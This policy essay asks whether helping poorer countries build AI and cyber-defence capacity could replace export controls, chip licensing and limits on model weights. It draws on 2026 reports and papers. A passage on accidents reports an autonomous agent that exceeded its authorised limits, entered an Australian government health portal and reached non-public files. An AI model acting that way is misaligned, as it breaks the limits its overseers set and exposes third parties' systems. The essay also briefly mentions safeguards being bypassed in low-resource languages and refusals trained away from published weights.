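# Whether Capacity-Building Can Replace Restrictions on the Spread of AI

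## The question and the terms it turns on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives governments, companies and criminals new ways to attack computer networks and other targets, and gives defenders new ways to protect them. Some countries have ready access to both kinds of tool, but many have access to neither. Three schools of thought offer remedies. The first favours capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries build the skills, institutions, computing and defences they lack. The second would use export controls (government licences for sending a technology abroad), limited release of models and coalitions of trusted states to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The third would trade access to the technology for commitments about its use. These policies can conflict, since some kinds of help provide the same capabilities that restrictions withhold. The question is whether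 capacity-building could serve the same purpose as restrictions and make them unnecessary.

In June 2026, a hypothetical but ordinary public hospital in a low-income country runs a mainstream operating system on its computers, some of which are several updates behind. It keeps patient records in a program that a small regional firm wrote. In April, the American company Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). The London policy institute Chatham House reported in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) that the company claimed the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Neither the hospital, its health ministry nor the firm that wrote the records program can use the model.

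The hospital still has some protection. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026), so repairs to the operating system should reach the hospital if somebody there installs them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 further partners, some of them in power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by scale makes sense for a company with few places to give, but it leaves out a firm whose records program runs in forty clinics.

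A hospital can be harmed by a cyberattack that wasn't aimed at it. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House described the disruption as accidental.

### Security inequity

Security inequity is the gap between countries in exposure to AI-enabled harm and in the means to prevent or withstand it. *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, by the Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha in Modern Diplomacy, divides the problem into an asymmetry of preparedness and an asymmetry of representation. Preparedness combines how much a country has to lose with how well it can protect it, and either can change without the other. It is clearer to separate exposure, means of defence, and a say in the rules, which is included because the rules help determine who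 obtains the means of defence.

Exposure depends on how much a country relies on software and how sound that software is, and it does not simply rise with poverty. In April 2025, 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and under 1 per cent in low-income ones, according to World Bank figures in the Chiang Rai Times' *AI Named Key Opportunity for Developing Nations* (2026). A country that uses little AI has fewer AI systems that can fail, but an attacker abroad can still use a model to attack a hospital that has never used one. Where people do take up AI, they may get a less safe version. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by a United Nations scientific panel, reports that users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages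 with little training text.

The means of defence include more than access to good tools. By June 2026 Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them. If the hospital received only the model, it would have a long list of faults and nobody to fix them. But access is also scarce. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, when its programme had about 200 partners.

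The best-known figure on the gap concerns the rules and comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body counted which states were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations, including the OECD's 2019 principles, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries were party to none, including 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states were party to at least one. Seven countries were party to all seven.

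That last number partly reflects the choice of sample. Only G7 members join a G7 statement, so no other state could have had a full score. The 118 is more reliable, because a country needed to join only one of the seven to stay off the list. But the count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it excludes participation solely through the European Union or the African Union. It therefore measures absence from the smaller groups where much of the early rule-writing happened.

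Some of this has changed. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of an independent scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (South Centre, 2026). A Global Dialogue open to all member states was to begin in Geneva on 6 July (UN News, 2026). More governments can therefore take part in the discussion, but the panel's role is scientific and it has no part in regulation. A few companies and governments still decide who may use which model and who may buy which chip.

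### Four routes of spread

AI proliferation occurs when more actors gain AI capabilities that can do serious harm. It includes a criminal gang gaining access to a model that writes working attack code, but not a translation app reaching a new market. These capabilities can spread through chips, model weights, know-how or hosted access, and a government's power to stop them differs greatly by route.

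Chips are the most familiar object of control because they are physical goods that cross borders. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and a government with authority over the suppliers can refuse a licence. A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them in a data centre abroad. The United States targeted such renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security,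 BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies getting round existing limits through third countries.

The rule mainly targets China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) shows that the embargo list also includes Afghanistan, Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few companies in those countries are likely to rent enough computing power to trigger the rule, but a control aimed at a strong rival still covers some of the countries with the fewest means of defence.

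Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored as files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A government can require a developer to guard its weights or forbid it to export them, but once the developer publishes them, as with open-weight models, copies spread and cannot be recalled. US policy on weights has loosened. A January 2025 rule put certain weights under export control, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for weights.

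Know-how, the skill of training and adapting models, moves with people and papers, and it looks like the hardest of the four routes to close. US export law reaches it in principle, since the statutory definition of "technology" covers information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials can therefore require a license for transferring a design document, or for disclosing it to a foreign engineer at an American company, but they cannot recall a published paper or search an engineer's memory.

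Hosted access means using a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. The developer can cut off a user within minutes, and the US government has ordered one to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert), and Fable 5 was again available worldwide (Fortune 2026), but the department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back (Cybersecurity News 2026). Its authority to impose one is doubtful. Mayer Brown pointed to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export, and to a bill before Congress that would grant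 that authority. A customer with employees in Canada had also sued.

A government with authority over the supplier can thus cut off hosted access quickly and chips more slowly. It can withhold weights only until somebody publishes or steals them, and it can do little about know-how. The hospital's own government controls no part of the supply, so it can do none of this. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI went further and predicted that, as the technology spreads, the "illusion" that any state or group of states could control it would diminish. Supporters of restriction dispute that forecast.

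### What capacity-building covers

Capacity-building is help that makes a country better able to use, govern or defend against AI. It can take the form of training, institutions, data, computing, money or tools. UN India's *AI explained* lists digital infrastructure, education, technical expertise and institutions as the investments countries need. Using, governing and defending against AI are separate abilities, and a country can gain one without the others.

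A nurse has the capacity to use AI when a model works in her language, on her phone, for a task she does every day. This takes more than access. "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist," said the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill at the launch of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The capacity to govern AI is the ability to write rules, test systems against them and act on the results. The panel warned that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on, The Next Web (2026) reported.

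The capacity to defend against misuse depends on the people who patch a hospital's computers, notice intruders and restore records after an attack. Spending on AI does not necessarily build this capacity. Chatham House judged the link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence to be weak. A ministry that puts every clinic online but hires no security staff increases both its capacity to use AI and its exposure to attack.

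The capacity to build AI, meaning to train advanced models at home, is by far the most expensive kind. The lack of affordable computing is among the greatest barriers for the Global South, according to the Inter Press Service's *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South*. The economist David Grigorian argued in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policy but can still adopt the technology. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, the UN panel likewise found that developing frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity.

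These distinctions show where help and restriction conflict. Teaching regulators to audit a model spreads nothing dangerous. Helping a country to train advanced models means supplying the chips, weights or know-how that restrictions are meant to limit. Help with defence falls in between. Installing patches and keeping backups gives attackers nothing, but a model that finds flaws for the hospital's technicians can find the same flaws for an attacker. Such a model is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

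### Three threats

Most export controls address misuse by states. States have money, patience and often their own engineers, so withholding a technology may only delay them. Capacity-building can protect a weak state from a strong one, but it can also equip a government that means to harm its neighbours or its own citizens.

Non-state groups, such as criminal gangs and terrorists, mostly use what others have made. According to Chatham House, Google reported in 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to find a software flaw. A gang that cannot train a frontier model depends on published weights, stolen weights or hosted access, so restricting those routes could constrain it more than a state. Good policing and sound software would also hurt it, and assistance can supply both. State and non-state threats overlap in practice. Investigators traced a second wave of malicious code in 2017, more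 damaging than the worm that hit the English hospitals, to a criminal group with Russian backing.

AI can also cause harm through accidents or loss of control, without anyone intending it. In June 2026 an autonomous agent (a program that plans and acts by itself) from the American developer OpenAI exceeded its authorised limits during a research task and entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. It reached non-public files, though a government investigation found no breach of patients' confidential data, and OpenAI did not notify Australia until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). A better-defended portal might have prevented this, but rules about which countries may obtain AI would not have, because the agent belonged to a leading developer in the country that writes many of those rules. However,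 each additional developer of such agents is another possible source of accidents, so restricting the spread of AI could also reduce this risk somewhat.

### What a substitute would have to do

Two policies are substitutes if more of one makes the other unnecessary. To replace a restriction, capacity-building must reduce the risk from the same threat by at least as much, and in time. Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a policy can reduce risk by lowering either. Restrictions mainly make attacks rarer or less capable, while capacity-building mainly makes them fail or do less damage.

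The size of the reduction depends on whose risk one counts. Withholding a flaw-finding model from the public may lower total risk by preventing many attacks, but increase security inequity by leaving the hospital further behind the banks and software companies that have the model. Training the hospital's staff could narrow that gap while barely changing the number of capable attackers. Anyone who claims that one policy replaces the other has to say whether the goal is lower total risk or less inequity.

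Capacity-building can replace a restriction only if it addresses the same threat. A programme that teaches civil servants to write AI law may do nothing about a gang with a stolen model, even if the programme is excellent. It would have to be compared with the restriction's effect on governance, which is probably small, and could not be counted as protection against the gang.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its caution as urgent, but Chatham House, which had no model to sell, thought cyber defence would need years to catch up. If both are right, a training programme that began that month would come too late for the first wave of attacks. Anthropic's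 forecast also weakens the case for restriction, because a limited release loses most of its protective value once rivals offer an equivalent. Restriction therefore gives defenders only some extra months. If engineers use that time to fix the hospital's records program, each policy makes the other more effective. Otherwise, the program will still have the same flaws when the first unrestricted model is released.

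## The case for development as a route to security

Supporters of capacity-building consider the hospital's records program before the model that an attacker might use against it. If the regional firm had staff to find and repair flaws in its software, and the hospital could restore its records overnight, it would matter less who obtained the model. People draw two conclusions from this. The weak claim is that rich countries should help poorer ones develop as well as restrict dangerous capabilities, and the strong claim is that they should help instead of restricting them.

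Little published work supports the strong claim. An opinion article in the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) comes close. The writer complained that chip controls limit equal access to innovation, and thought AI too interconnected to govern through "unilateral pressure or exclusive alliances". But the proposed remedy was "genuine multilateralism", and rules that all states write together could still include restrictions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) goes further, describing current policy as security through scarcity, which countries of the Global South experience as "enforced technological underdevelopment". The paper argues that regulating developers based on computing power keeps local firms out of the market and leaves their countries renting software from the North. Its subtitle, *Economic Interests and the Subversion of Weaponization Controls*, suggests that it objects to controls on computing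 rather than to all controls.

Most authors make only the weak claim. *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper on giving poorer countries a larger role in AI, looks for remedies that also address the security and commercial concerns of the leading AI states. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly asked for fair access to computing and data in a statement printed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and also called safety and security critical priorities.

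Five arguments could support either claim. They concern weak links, institutions, legitimacy, demand and local fit.

### Weak links

Countries share networks, so damage in one can spread to others. Attackers tend to look for badly defended machines, which they can use to enter a better-protected network or to launch attacks elsewhere. If defending such a machine costs less than the damage it would pass on to rich countries, they protect themselves by paying for the defence.

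The attacks of 2017 support the claim about shared networks. Chatham House cited them as examples of a small attack growing as it passes through interdependent systems. The worm that disrupted English hospitals kept spreading until a researcher found how to switch it off. But England is a rich country, and its hospitals were among the vulnerable systems. Neglected software may indicate vulnerability better than national income does. India has a large technology industry but runs huge volumes of financial and government transactions on old software. In The Indian Express' *Mythos shows that in age of AI, no system is safe*, a cybersecurity specialist warned that Anthropic's partner programme leaves such systems almost untouched.

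A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 shows what a weakly defended state can lose. The attack hit more than 20 government agencies, led the government to declare a national emergency and cost about 2.4 per cent of annual GDP, according to *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025). Losses of that size are a strong reason for Costa Rica to spend on defence but a weaker reason for its neighbours to help pay, because the figure covers only Costa Rica's own losses.

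A reader commenting on *The AI governance gaps in developing countries* compared such gaps to a hole in a bucket. The comparison also counts against the argument, since a bucket still leaks when most of its holes are mended. An attacker who finds one country well defended can try the next, so partial progress may bring outsiders little protection, and full progress would take a long time. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations*, a forum post, argues that most developing countries lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI by 2030. They would need technical staff in hospitals and power companies, working supply chains, plans for epidemics and ministries that people trust, and outsiders can't speed up most of these. The post therefore rejects the idea that better defences in rich countries would make incautious release acceptable.

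The post considers three shortcuts. Some protections might be easy to adopt, as airport security procedures were after 2001, but the author could think of none that would deal with the most serious attacks. Others might be hard to invent but easy to copy, though the author expects few of these. Poor governments could also buy protection from foreign companies. The author concedes that this might reduce risk, but dislikes it because it would leave those governments dependent. The author calls these beliefs tentative and gives no measurements.

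Defenders of the weak-link argument can answer that much of the work only has to be done once. A repair to the records program protects all forty clinics once they install it, whether or not the country has a cyber agency. Outside help can also arrive before local institutions mature. Chatham House proposed that an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, should also exchange news of threats and support response teams that work across borders. Neither measure requires a country to build a complete defence by 2030. But the repair still has to reach the clinics before the attacker does, so the argument supports giving help but not ending the restrictions that allow time for it.

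### Institutions

To carry out an AI agreement at home, a government needs people who can inspect systems, investigate breaches and respond when an attack succeeds. If a state employs nobody who can do this, its signature adds little to anyone's safety, and paying for the staff may improve security more than another declaration would.

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai found that some governments' agencies lack people who can evaluate a model, draft a contract for buying one or enforce a rule about its use. They noted that strategies and ethical principles are fairly easy to produce, while regulators and their budgets are hard to sustain. One of their targets is to place three to five certified technical regulators in each least developed country within three years, which suggests how few these countries have now.

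*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) addresses the same shortage across Africa. Kenya was then the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The paper proposes an African institute to do research, testing and training for the whole continent. A shared institute would suit countries that cannot afford their own, though it could not fine a company or shut down a service unless member governments gave it that power.

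A government that has the power to act can do so quickly. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, cites the countries that blocked an AI tool people were using to make explicit fake images. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. Both governments could block it because its users connected to it over the internet.

They could not have done the same to a private group running a downloaded model on its own machines. In mid-2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, and the security company Semgrep tested it on a common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether users are allowed to see the records they request. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, against 37 per cent for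 the best of three publicly available Claude models. Running GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found. This flaw matters in software such as a hospital records program, and no regulator would know that anyone was looking for it.

Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, qualified the finding because detecting a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. He thought no open-weight model at the time came close to Mythos at the second task, but this is reassuring only until one does.

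The better reply is that institutions include more than regulators. An incident-response team can disconnect infected machines and restore a hospital's records regardless of who wrote the attack or which model they used. The team does little to prevent attempted attacks, but an export rule does no better once a model's weights are public. A government worried about downloaded models would want developers to be careful before they publish, and response teams to be ready in case a developer is careless.

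### Legitimacy

The third argument is that governments are more likely to help control AI misuse if the system for doing so benefits them and they had a part in designing it. Control depends on many governments reporting incidents, checking cargoes and arresting hackers. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the present system meets neither condition, because Western governments and companies dominate the rule-making, and unequal access to education, digital infrastructure and decisions keeps other countries in a cycle of dependency and exclusion.

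Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, an article for the American legal site Lawfare, identifies two problems with rules that wealthy nations write and impose on other countries. The rules will lack the political legitimacy that governments need to carry them out. They will also be badly made, because the people writing them do not know the legal traditions, priorities and means of enforcement of the countries where the rules must apply. This second problem would remain even if every government were eager to comply.

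Pressure can sometimes get governments to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Okolo's own article lists Malaysia's tighter controls on the smuggling of chips to China among the changes that countries made to avoid American economic and immigration restrictions. And a government that receives a full share of AI's benefits may still leave enforcement to others, since it gains from a safer world whether or not it contributes.

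One answer is that pressure works best on conduct the stronger state can observe. American officials can find out whether chips are leaving a Malaysian port. But if a ministry notices an intrusion and keeps quiet, they may never learn of it, so getting early warning of intrusions depends on trust. The distinction is plausible, but Okolo gives no example of a government that stopped policing a danger because others had excluded it from the benefits.

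If the argument is right, the kind of help governments receive matters. Cai and Guan are sceptical of conference seats, which they say do not change who holds power over AI. They would rather see developing countries able to evaluate models, regulate what they buy and obtain computing power. On their view, a seat at a summit would do little for the hospital's ministry unless it also had someone who could read the technical papers.

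### Demand

Governments want AI for clinics, farms, tax offices and armies. If they can buy what they need openly and on acceptable terms, they have less reason to smuggle chips, steal model weights or deal with suppliers who don't vet their buyers. Open trade also leaves records, so other countries can see who has what.

In *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, Muğurtay (2024) makes the related argument that unequal access pushes developing countries towards cheaper suppliers under authoritarian governments, with China as the main example. This does not by itself show that countries denied AI will seek it covertly, because a government that can buy a Chinese system on the open market may have no need for secrecy.

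A more serious difficulty is that a stronger state may be a more dangerous one. Some governments want AI to watch their opponents, and tools for diagnosing crop disease won't satisfy them. Muğurtay cites a count of 155 AI projects that 64 countries imported from China between 2000 and 2017. He describes sales of surveillance technology to Serbia and a "Safe City" project in Ghana that uses Huawei's AI, and adds that France and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, export such systems too. He argues that loose export controls, aid without conditions and weak institutions make it easier for the receiving governments to misuse what they import. *The LLM Mirage*, though hostile to controls on computing, also records how imported AI contributes to automated over-policing, exclusion by biometric systems and the suppression of dissent.

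A government with better AI might be less inclined to buy stolen technology, but it might also find it easier to track journalists or break into its neighbours' networks.

In reply, Muğurtay proposes combining technology transfer with cooperation on regulation, so that countries get both affordable AI and adequate safeguards. Okolo similarly wants American help to favour systems that outsiders can audit and that answer to democratic oversight, with local people defining what that means. These conditions would reduce the danger if the supplier could check and enforce them. But aid with enforceable conditions is close to the bargain that the third school proposes, and a supplier who refuses governments that reject the conditions is restricting the technology. It is therefore hard to support the strong claim with the demand argument, at least for systems with obvious uses in repression or war.

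### Fit

AI systems fail in different ways in different places. Local people are likely to notice first, while a developer on another continent may have neither the data nor a commercial reason to look. Danish cites an analysis finding that more than 90 per cent of the datasets for training AI came from Europe and North America, and fewer than 4 per cent from Africa. Cai and Guan point to uses that debates about frontier models barely mention, such as early warnings for farmers, public health screening and teaching in several languages.

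Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, conclude that researchers in these countries should test models in local languages and measure how AI affects matters such as informal work, instead of copying the work of existing safety bodies. Informal work employs many people but appears in few official records. They also suggest that regional organisations could pool scientific talent and speak for their members on the largest risks.

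Much of this does not address the threats that restrictions target. Local testers are the right people to catch a health assistant that misreads symptoms in Hausa and could hurt patients, but fixing it will not stop a gang from attacking the hospital. An operating system has the same flaws whatever language its users speak. Local testing also cannot protect a country from a failure in a leading laboratory abroad. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* warns that developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on positive human values, and that the result could be catastrophic. The paper calls for people who care about the Global South to influence how others develop such systems, which is a different task from adapting the finished product.

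The two sets of risks overlap where a model's protections are weaker in some languages, because an attacker anywhere can write a request in one of them. A tester who finds the gap in Hausa can help the developer close it for everyone. Local knowledge then strengthens the restrictions that a developer places on its own model. Among the five arguments, this is perhaps the clearest case of help and restriction complementing each other, and it costs little. It works only if the developer acts on what testers find and still controls the model, and a publisher of open weights no longer has that control.

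### Whether poor countries can afford safety

A finance minister might accept all five arguments and still say that safety must wait until the country is richer, because an AI safety office has to compete with needs such as internet access. Danish reports that only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones, and cites an International Telecommunication Union estimate that closing that gap by 2030 would cost between 2.6 and 2.8 trillion US dollars.

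Wiaterek and Perlo call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy". They argue that laws, trained staff and safety agencies prepare a country to build a lasting AI industry. People adopt AI if they trust it, and trust depends on safeguards that suit their circumstances. A government that knows its own priorities is also less likely to accept whatever foreign companies offer. Wiaterek and Perlo think investing in these capacities could bring significant growth, perhaps exponential in extreme scenarios, but give no estimate.

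The article with Adan supports this with four cases. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than 2 billion dollars and never operated, which Wiaterek and colleagues attribute to ignoring local risks such as limited engineering capacity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, builds safety standards into its wider training and infrastructure programmes. Kenya's mobile payment service M-PESA won users because its security and institutional backing reassured them. India used its experience with public digital systems and its 2023 G20 presidency to promote rules that include safety from the start.

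M-PESA is the most convincing of these because its mechanism is clear. People will not put their wages into a system that loses their money. But M-PESA's security protected the same customers who chose it. When criminals misuse AI, the victims are often people who never chose the product, such as the hospital's patients, so the market gives its maker less reason to protect them. The article also reports that public trust in AI is already high in Global Majority countries, so extra safety spending has less room to increase it.

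The other three examples are weaker evidence. One failed plant is not enough to separate the effect of poor engineering from the effects of money or politics. The atomic agency example includes a method but no result. India has a huge market and a strong diplomatic service, so its success in shaping rules is a poor guide for a small state. All four examples illustrate the thesis, but none compares countries that invested in safety with similar countries that did not.

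More importantly, Wiaterek and her co-authors argue that security helps development, while this school needs the reverse. Its five arguments hold that development helps security, and partly the security of other countries. If Wiaterek and Perlo are right, a poor government has a selfish reason to pay for defences, which makes capacity-building easier to promote but does not show how much safer anyone else would be. They do not claim that such investment could replace export controls, so their position is the weak one.

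### What the programmes would provide

Danish wrote the paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, but the views are Danish's own. Danish recommends a "smart mix" of regulation, with general laws for society-wide risks, specific rules for industries such as insurance and medicine, and regular revision as officials learn what works. Safety institutes would test models before the public could use them. Danish also calls for technology transfer and technical help from abroad. Managing AI's risks and teaching people to use the technology would come first, with greater investment in institutions in the longer term. That order may suit a development ministry, but it would delay some of the staffing that the institutional argument depends on. These recommendations would make sense with or without controls on chips, so they support only the weak claim.

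Cai and Guan offer five proposals. Governments would hold regular summits on AI capability and development alongside the existing safety summits. The World Bank and regional banks would help set up a fund for capacity-building. Neighbouring countries would accept the results of each other's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems. Contracts with foreign suppliers would include terms that let the buyer leave. States with little capacity would begin with data protection and public purchasing before attempting complex rules. Cai and Guan warn that aid limited to equipment or short courses leaves countries dependent on the vendor once the project ends. They published the report for the 2026 World AI Conference, as China prepared to found its own AI cooperation organisation, but they apply their contract terms to Chinese, American and European partners alike. They also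 call safety assessment "indispensable", so theirs is the weak claim.

Two further papers suggest how to pay for such work and where to start. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building capacity, which would be attractive to governments that cannot borrow more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes first assessing how ready each country is to govern AI, then setting priorities in phases. Targets would need careful design, because a government could open a regulator's office and count it as a success without hiring anyone able to test a model.

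Okolo addresses a different audience, arguing that the United States should pay for capacity-building because it would benefit. Capable partners make more reliable allies than countries that depend on America's adversaries for critical technology, and their growing markets offer business to American firms. If the United States doesn't get involved, China and Russia may shape the standards that apply to most of the world's users. She proposes using American money to train local auditors and regulators, and holding exchanges between their agencies and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. She also wants the US government to require American companies to export more small, open models that local researchers can adapt, since data centres take years to build. Above all, she asks for commitments that survive a change of president.

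This argument concerns American interests, which can differ from everyone's safety. Washington may benefit when an ally has powerful AI, even if that alarms the ally's neighbours. Okolo criticises policy that aims only to contain China, and objects to the January 2025 export rule, which put most Global Majority countries under quotas for advanced chips. But she accepts that concerns about Chinese AI are legitimate and does not call for an end to all controls, so she too is making the weak claim.

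Even the weak claim conflicts with restriction. Few supporters of export controls would object to training auditors or restoring hospital records. But Cai and Guan also want every region to have a shared computing centre with at least 10,000 high-end chips, and want contracts to set conditions for access to source code or model weights. A centre of that size in Southeast Asia or Brazil could need an American licence under the rule of November 2026. The centre's supporters would describe it as a way to run health and farming models in local languages, but the licensing official would have to ask what else it could train and who else might rent time on it.

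## The case for restricting the spread of AI

Supporters of restriction worry that one small group with a capable enough model could do damage that the good uses of AI would not make up for. This worry applies even when an official who licenses chips for a regional computing centre may be confident that almost everyone there will use them well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, makes the strongest case for this view.

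### Actors that threats may not stop

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power trying to dominate the others through AI may be deterred, because it needs large data centres that its rivals could sabotage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They consider rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, less predictable. Since threats may not change what these actors intend, governments have to limit what they can do.

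Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and they argue that a similar group could do far worse if an AI system explained how to design a pathogen, obtain the materials and spread it. They add that some models without biological safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. The attack shows that some people are willing to commit mass murder, but the test scores are weaker evidence that AI would give them the ability they lack, because knowing the answers is different from being able to do the laboratory work.

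The argument applies less well to pariah states than to terrorists, because a government has a capital and an army to lose. But threats have not stopped North Korea from stealing billions through hacking, an example the paper mentions in a different context.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

The paper proposes compute security for chips, information security for model weights and research ideas, and AI security for models that the public can use.

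Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip some of this if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared inventory, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that chips declared obsolete were no longer in use. A chip can also work out its own location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip's built-in software could shut it down in the wrong place, or require regular permission to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to stop all smuggling.

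Proponents of restrictions concentrate on chips because chips are physical objects and computing power is so important to AI. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good reason to think that a group without many chips cannot train a frontier model. It is weaker evidence that the group cannot use one, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A gang that has stolen or downloaded a model's weights may need only a few machines to run it.

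Information security is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Developers would give only staff who need the weights access to them, and would look for employees who might leak them under foreign pressure or because they believe everyone should have the technology. Governments would help vet recruits and share what they know about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues want defences strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists. They do not call for defences that could stop a superpower's best spies, because they think that standard would take years to reach and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies.

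Some proponents of restrictions consider the public release of dangerous models' weights potentially a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because release gives the weights to terrorists as well as to the rival. They therefore propose an international ban, drawing on the Biological Weapons Convention, on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would not affect most open-weight models, including those a small firm might use to repair a hospital's records program.

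AI security deals with people who use a model through its developer. The developer can train the model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, filter inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing relates to weapons. It can also check who its customers are and offer trusted access, so that a virologist with a verified need could use functions that a new anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing for developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

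Some models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded. Because even strong safeguards can fail, the paper recommends several layers of protection, each covering for faults in the others. But all these layers depend on information security, because once somebody publishes the weights, the filters and identity checks disappear together and users can train away the refusals.

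### Why better defences may not be enough

Someone who favours development could accept all this and still prefer to spend the money on hospitals, response teams and vaccines. Supporters of restriction reply that defenders have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The danger that a single group could cause a catastrophe is a reason to demand a great deal from any policy, but not a reason to prefer restriction to defence. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand groups each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A restriction that leaves only a hundred of the groups able to try lowers this to just under 10 per cent, but so do defences that stop nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks. To prefer the restriction, one has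 to believe that defences cannot stop that many.

That belief is plausible for biological attacks. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many known viruses still have no cure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the strategy of investing heavily in protective technologies, because biological weapons and some other new technologies look much easier to attack with than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI catastrophe.

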